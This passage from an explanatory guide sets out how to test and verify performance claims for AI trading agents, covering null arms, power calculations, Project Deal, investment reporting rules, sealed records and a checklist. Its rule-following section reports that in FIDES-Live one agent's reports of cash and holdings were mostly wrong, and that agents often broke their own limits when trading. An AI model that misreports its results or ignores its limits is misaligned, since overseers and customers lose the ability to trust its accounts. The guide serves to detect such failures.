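Registration allows changes and lets readers see them. In the banking study's pilot, agents handled 97.3 to 100 per cent of cases correctly in every harness, which left almost no room for differences. The researchers made the tasks harder before the main run, kept the hypotheses and measures, and disclosed the change. Zhang logged three changes to his audit of 91 papers. One corrected a script that had selected papers by the wrong criterion and so guaranteed a result of 100 per cent for one of his predictions.

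Finally, the operator opens an account for each copy and funds all of these accounts on the same day from one listed bank account. The bank statement then shows whether any copies are missing from the list, as it did in the original claim.

### Running the test

The simplest rule is to freeze the model and harness until the end date. If the operator has to change something, they should log the date and reason, and report the results before and after the change separately. Software can also tie each trade to a declared version. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a trading agent that submits a proof with every trade, showing that the decision came from its declared configuration. Producing a decision and its proof took 4.2 or 5.8 seconds, depending on the method, which is fast enough for an agent that trades hourly but too slow for one that competes on speed.

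The same log should record human interventions, including vetoes, pauses and restarts. *Prediction Arena* (2026) banned them when it gave six models the same data and tools and $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, an American exchange for betting on events. A ban would be wrong for a product whose customers approve every order, because it would test a different product. For such a product, the log should also include rejected orders, so that a checker can estimate what the agent would have earned without the vetoes.

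The comparison strategies should trade during the same hours and pay the same costs, preferably with real money. Four newer models joined Prediction Arena in March 2026 with simulated funds, and their orders always went through. The live accounts' orders often failed because nobody would trade at their price, so the researchers consider it inappropriate to compare the two groups directly.

A test also needs a *null arm*, a group of identical agents whose results show how large a difference chance alone can produce. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, the DX Research Group reports that agents with identical prompts ended up about $3,500 apart. It also reports that, of two otherwise identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, one made $21 and the other lost $88. If a new prompt beats the old one by less than the gap between identical agents, the result isn't evidence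 that the new prompt is better.

A broker or custodian should hold the money and send its statements straight to an outside checker, who also receives the agents' logs as the agents write them. The checker needs the statements because consistent logs can describe trades that never reached a market. In *FIDES-Live*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined 7,609 rounds of simulated trading by AI agents and found that every change in cash and holdings matched the recorded trades. On the end date, the operator should publish every account on the list, including those that stopped early.

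### What extra copies buy

Running more copies seems an obvious way to get an answer sooner. Suppose each copy's daily excess return has a standard deviation of s, and any two copies have a correlation of r. The sum of n copies' returns contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The second term shrinks as the operator adds copies, but the first doesn't, because it comes from luck that all the copies share. As Xu and colleagues put it, additional reruns "do not create independent market histories". At a correlation of 0.5, ten copies leave 55 per cent of the variance of a single copy, and a thousand leave 50 per cent. The length of test needed is proportional to this variance, so if one copy would need 100 days, ten would need 55 and a thousand would need 50.

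A second market helps more. If five of the ten copies trade in a market where their results correlate at only 0.1 with those of the other five, the variance falls to 35 per cent and the test shortens to 35 days. The claim then has to be about the agent's average performance across both markets.

### A worked comparison of two models

Suppose the operator wants to know whether Claude Fable 5 trades better than a Qwen model in the same harness. The operator runs ten copies of each model, each with its own $10,000 account. All 20 copies have the same prompt, tools and limits, and decide at the same minute. Each day, the operator records the average return of the Claude copies minus the average return of the Qwen copies. This subtraction cancels out market moves that affect both models equally.

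As before, the sample size is the number of days, not trades. (The DX Research Group found that intervals calculated from individual positions were about 2.5 times too narrow.) The variance of the daily difference is

2s² × [r − q + (1 − r)/n]

where r is the correlation between copies of the same model and q is the correlation between copies of different models. A pilot can supply rough values for all three inputs. Here s is 2.5 per cent, r is 0.5 and q is 0.4. With ten copies of each model, the daily difference has a standard deviation of 1.37 per cent.

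Either model could turn out better, so the test is two-sided. For 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, the number of days required is the variance multiplied by (2.80/d)², where d is the true daily lead in per cent.

| Copies of each model | Standard deviation of daily difference (%) | Days to detect a lead of 0.5% a day | Days to detect a lead of 0.15% a day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.74 | 236 | 2,617 |
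| 10 | 1.37 | 59 | 655 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 42 | 458 |
| 1,000 | 1.12 | 40 | 439 |

Extra copies stop helping because copies of one model share trading habits. If Claude tends to buy chip stocks, a good quarter for chip stocks lifts all its copies, and even with a thousand copies we couldn't tell whether that preference was wise or lucky. If r and q were equal, a test with a hundred copies of each model would detect the smaller lead in 22 days, but they seem unlikely to be equal, given how differently the Opus and Grok agents traded in the swarm experiment.

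The operator can also create a null arm without adding accounts, by splitting the ten Claude copies at random into two groups of five and comparing them in the same way. Over 59 days, a gap of 9 points between the groups would be unremarkable.

### When the test is unaffordable

A test that runs ten copies of each model would take about three months to detect a lead of 0.5 per cent a day. That lead adds up to 126 percentage points a year, and few people expect one model to beat another by that much. Detecting a lead of 0.15 per cent a day, or 38 points a year, would take 655 trading days, about 2.6 years. Detecting a lead of 4 points a year, which many investors would gladly switch models for, would take about 230 years.

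The main obstacle is the test's length, not the cost of inference. The developers would probably replace both models before the 655 days were over, so the answer would come too late to use. Reducing the agents' leverage wouldn't shorten the test, because it would shrink the lead and the daily variation by the same proportion. Inference would cost about $13,300 at four calls a day and the prices in the DX Research Group's replay, or about $68,000 if the agents did as much research as those in the swarm experiment. The operator would also have $200,000 tied up in the accounts and at risk.

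A live-money test therefore can't settle which model earns more, but the operator can still test a narrower claim with a measure less exposed to market luck.

#### Forecast accuracy

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) tests agents on the probabilities they give for events that people are betting on at Polymarket. The agents place no bets themselves. Each forecast gets a Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If the market says 60 per cent, the agent says 80 per cent and the event happens, the market scores 0.16 and the agent 0.04. The difference, 0.12, is the agent's edge on that question.

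They calculate that detecting an average edge of 0.02 with 80 per cent power takes about 350 forecasts, or 50 days at seven questions a day. An edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400 forecasts. The calculation assumes that outcomes are independent and that the agent typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points. An agent whose probabilities were exactly right would have an expected edge of 0.0225 under these assumptions, so an edge of 0.02 requires nearly perfect judgement about when to disagree with the market. In their simulation of 350 forecasts, the best simulated agents had edges of 0.003 to 0.005, none of them statistically significant. Forecasting tests are faster than profit tests, but they still take a long time when the edge is small.

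#### Rule-following and truthful reports

Failures to follow rules can show up within days. In FIDES-Live, ten models traded cryptocurrency with simulated money for eight days. The DeepSeek model gave a valid decision in 98.7 per cent of rounds, but only 14.3 per cent of its scorable reports were in the right format and gave the correct cash, account value, holdings and number of completed orders. Some of the failures may be formatting errors, but the reports still need checking before anyone relies on them.

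Averages can mislead too. The agents could set their own limits, such as a minimum share in cash, and they met 94.4 per cent of them overall. They met 97.6 per cent when they proposed no trades but only 62.6 per cent when they proposed trades, which is when limits matter most.

#### Scored decisions

A test can also give two models the same cases and mark each decision right or wrong. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) notes that the variance of the difference in score on each case is at most the share of cases on which their answers differ. That share was 32.5 per cent in its pilot on maths problems. At that share, a test would need about 1,020 independent cases to detect a difference in accuracy of 5 percentage points, or 255 to detect one of 10. An agent could work through either number in about a day.

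Each test case needs a known right answer, though. Scoring a trade by whether the price later rose lets market luck back into the results, and the DX Research Group's replay, which scored decisions against later prices, couldn't separate its three models. Better cases have a right answer that doesn't depend on what happens next, such as refusing an order that would break the agent's risk limit.

### Project Deal

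A controlled test with real goods can produce an answer in a week if the design removes most of the luck. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) set up a marketplace for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent and a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

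Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In Runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only Run A was binding, and participants didn't learn this until they had completed a survey about all four runs. Agents in Run A made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants brought in the goods and exchanged them.

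Comparing the same people and items across runs showed a difference between the models.

| Outcome | Advantage with Opus | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price of the same item, sold by each model | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price paid when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Price received when selling, all four runs | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |

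These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. The first three of the five comparisons would remain statistically significant after Holm's correction.

The design worked because the model changed while the seller, the item and the instructions stayed the same. A live trading test can't repeat its market like this. Participants' opinions would have been a much poorer guide, since they rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other preferred the Haiku run.

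However, Runs B and C, which compared the two models, did not involve real transactions. Only Run A exchanged real goods, and it used one model. An Opus agent may also have completed two more deals partly by taking them from Haiku agents, so giving everyone Opus wouldn't necessarily add two deals each. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, trading with colleagues. The result is good evidence that Opus bargains better than Haiku in a friendly market, but weaker evidence about markets where strangers try to exploit the agents.

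### Records that others can check

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPM*, built a simulation in which agents manage $1 million of American shares, and used it to test models on 44 trading days from March to May 2026. No real money was involved, but a live test could copy most of the records it produces for each run:

- a time stamp on every piece of information, which the software uses to block anything not yet available when the agent decides
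- a certificate marked pass, fail or unknown for leaks from the future
- the return recalculated at zero, half, one and a half times and double the actual trading costs
- a report on whether the portfolio kept within its limits
- the profit or loss on each share, which must add up to the total
- a hash of the data, so that others can confirm they have the same version.

Two of the five models that adjusted their portfolios every day beat an index fund before costs but trailed it once costs were counted. The fund gained 5.8 per cent. GPT-4o mini gained 6.8 per cent before costs and 5.1 per cent after them, and Qwen3-Max gained 7.4 per cent before and 4.8 per cent after.

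OpenPM also gives simple rules the same information as the models. Other models first scored the candidate shares, and a rule then split the money equally among the top-scoring ones. The rule beat all five models that tried to choose better weights when the scores came from DeepSeek, but four of the five beat the rule when the scores came from GPT-5. An operator who tested only with GPT-5's scores would have concluded that choosing the weights requires a language model.

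The models' ranking also changed with how often they traded. With DeepSeek's scores, GPT-5 came first of the five when the models bought once and held, and last when they traded daily. A registered plan should therefore fix how often the agent may trade, though Cai and colleagues warn that their results come from one short period and, for daily trading, from single runs.

### How investment firms must report results

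Investment firms have had rules about track records for decades. CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, maintains a voluntary code called the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS). It issued the current edition in June 2019 (CFA Institute, 2019) and has continued to revise the guidance. Its *Work in Process* page lists a draft open for comment until 15 December 2026.

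The central idea in GIPS is the *composite*, which groups portfolios with a similar strategy and reports their average return, weighted by size, according to CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards Handbook for Firms* (2020). A composite of the operator's 200 copies would have shown the average result instead of the best one. CFA Institute's *Ten Takeaways from the GIPS Standards Conference* (2020) explains that firms must include every real account that belongs to a single client and pays fees. But copies that an operator funds with its own money pay no fees, so the operator could apparently leave them out. A test of agents needs a stricter rule that includes every funded account.

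The SEC's marketing rule is law, but it covers only investment advisers' advertisements. The SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026), last updated on 15 January, gives the staff's answers to questions about the rule. An adviser that shows returns before fees must also show them after fees, for the same period and by the same method. Except for private funds, the advertisement must give returns over one, five and ten years, or over the portfolio's whole life if that is shorter. A 60-day-old account could therefore appear with its 60-day return. The staff allow an adviser to show a single successful investment's return before fees, without an after-fee figure, as long as the whole portfolio's returns before and after fees are at least as prominent.

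The January update concerns advisers whose fees have risen. Slides from CFA Institute (2026) give the example of an adviser whose first two funds charged 1 per cent a year plus 10 per cent of profits, and whose latest fund charges 2 per cent a year plus 20 per cent of profits. Some advisers had thought they must always recalculate old returns using the higher fees. The staff now say this depends on the circumstances, including what the advertisement discloses. The recalculated returns are more useful for judging an agent, because the customer will pay today's fees.

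Both sets of rules help investors see what clients actually earned. They don't require a firm to fix an end date in advance or run a null arm, so a record that complies with either set can still be due to luck.

### Independence, cost and secrecy

An outside checker whom the operator chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The contract should set a fee before the first trade that doesn't depend on the result, and it should let the checker publish unfavorable results without the operator's permission. The checker shouldn't own a stake in the operator. Investment firms face the same problem, and GARP (2026), an association of risk professionals, reports that recent changes to GIPS include standards for verifiers that reinforce independence and disclosure.

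A small operator may be unable to afford a formal audit, but most of the protection is cheap. Publishing a hash costs nothing, brokers already produce statements, and a university group or a competitor could hold the logs. If money is short, the operator should drop the auditor's formal opinion before the list of accounts.

Secrecy is a more serious objection. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an agent's activity on a blockchain reveals its owner's portfolio and trading strategy. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that competitors could reconstruct a private strategy even from performance data, such as response times and decision records. Exposing the strategy during a test could destroy the advantage the test was meant to measure.

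*Sealed records* answer much of this objection. Each evening, the operator combines the day's orders with a long random number, calculates the hash and publishes only the hash. The random number prevents competitors from calculating the hash of every likely order and looking for a match. Months later, the operator publishes the orders and the number so that anyone can check them against the hash. Foresight Arena handles forecasts this way, which also stops agents from copying one another.

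An operator could cheat by sealing one set of orders that bets on a rise and another that bets on a fall, then opening only the winner. The plan should therefore require exactly one seal per listed account per day, including days without trades, and treat an account with an unopened seal as a total loss. The broker still has to confirm the trades, because a seal shows when the operator wrote the orders, not that the trades happened.

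Delaying publication of the trading records by a few months protects an agent that trades daily on the news. It gives less protection to an agent that holds positions for a year, since those positions may still be open when the records come out. The operator of such an agent could show the trades only to the checker and publish just each account's daily returns.

### A checklist for reading someone else's claim

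The first few questions take minutes, and a bad answer to any of them may be reason enough to stop.

| Check | What to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which model version, harness, market and dates, and which ability? | Only a brand name and a percentage |
| Money | Was it real, and who outside the company confirmed the balance? | Screenshots, or "live" prices with pretend money |
| Accounts | Where is the list of every account from the first day? | One account, with no record of what funded it |
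| Plan | What proves that the end date and measure came first? | The record ends just after a good run |
| Changes | When did the model, the prompt or the rules change? | One unbroken record across several versions |
| People | Who chose the strategy, and who could block a decision? | Nobody kept a log |
| Costs | Does the result include fees, slippage, open positions and inference? | Only closed trades at on-screen prices |
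| Market | What did the same exposure earn on the same days? | A comparison with cash, or with nothing |
| Hidden risk | What would a sudden 30 per cent fall have cost? | Very smooth gains and no list of positions |
| Luck | How many days are there, and how wide is the interval? | A count of trades in place of days |
| Trials | How many copies, prompts and settings did the operator try? | "Just this one", without dated proof |
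| Backtest | Does it start after the model's training cutoff? | A long history and a recent model |
| Shops and tasks | Who chose the customers or jobs, and who judged success? | Failed attempts left out as "tests" |
| Checker | Who paid for the check, and could the checker publish a bad result? | The operator, the judge and the seller are the same company |
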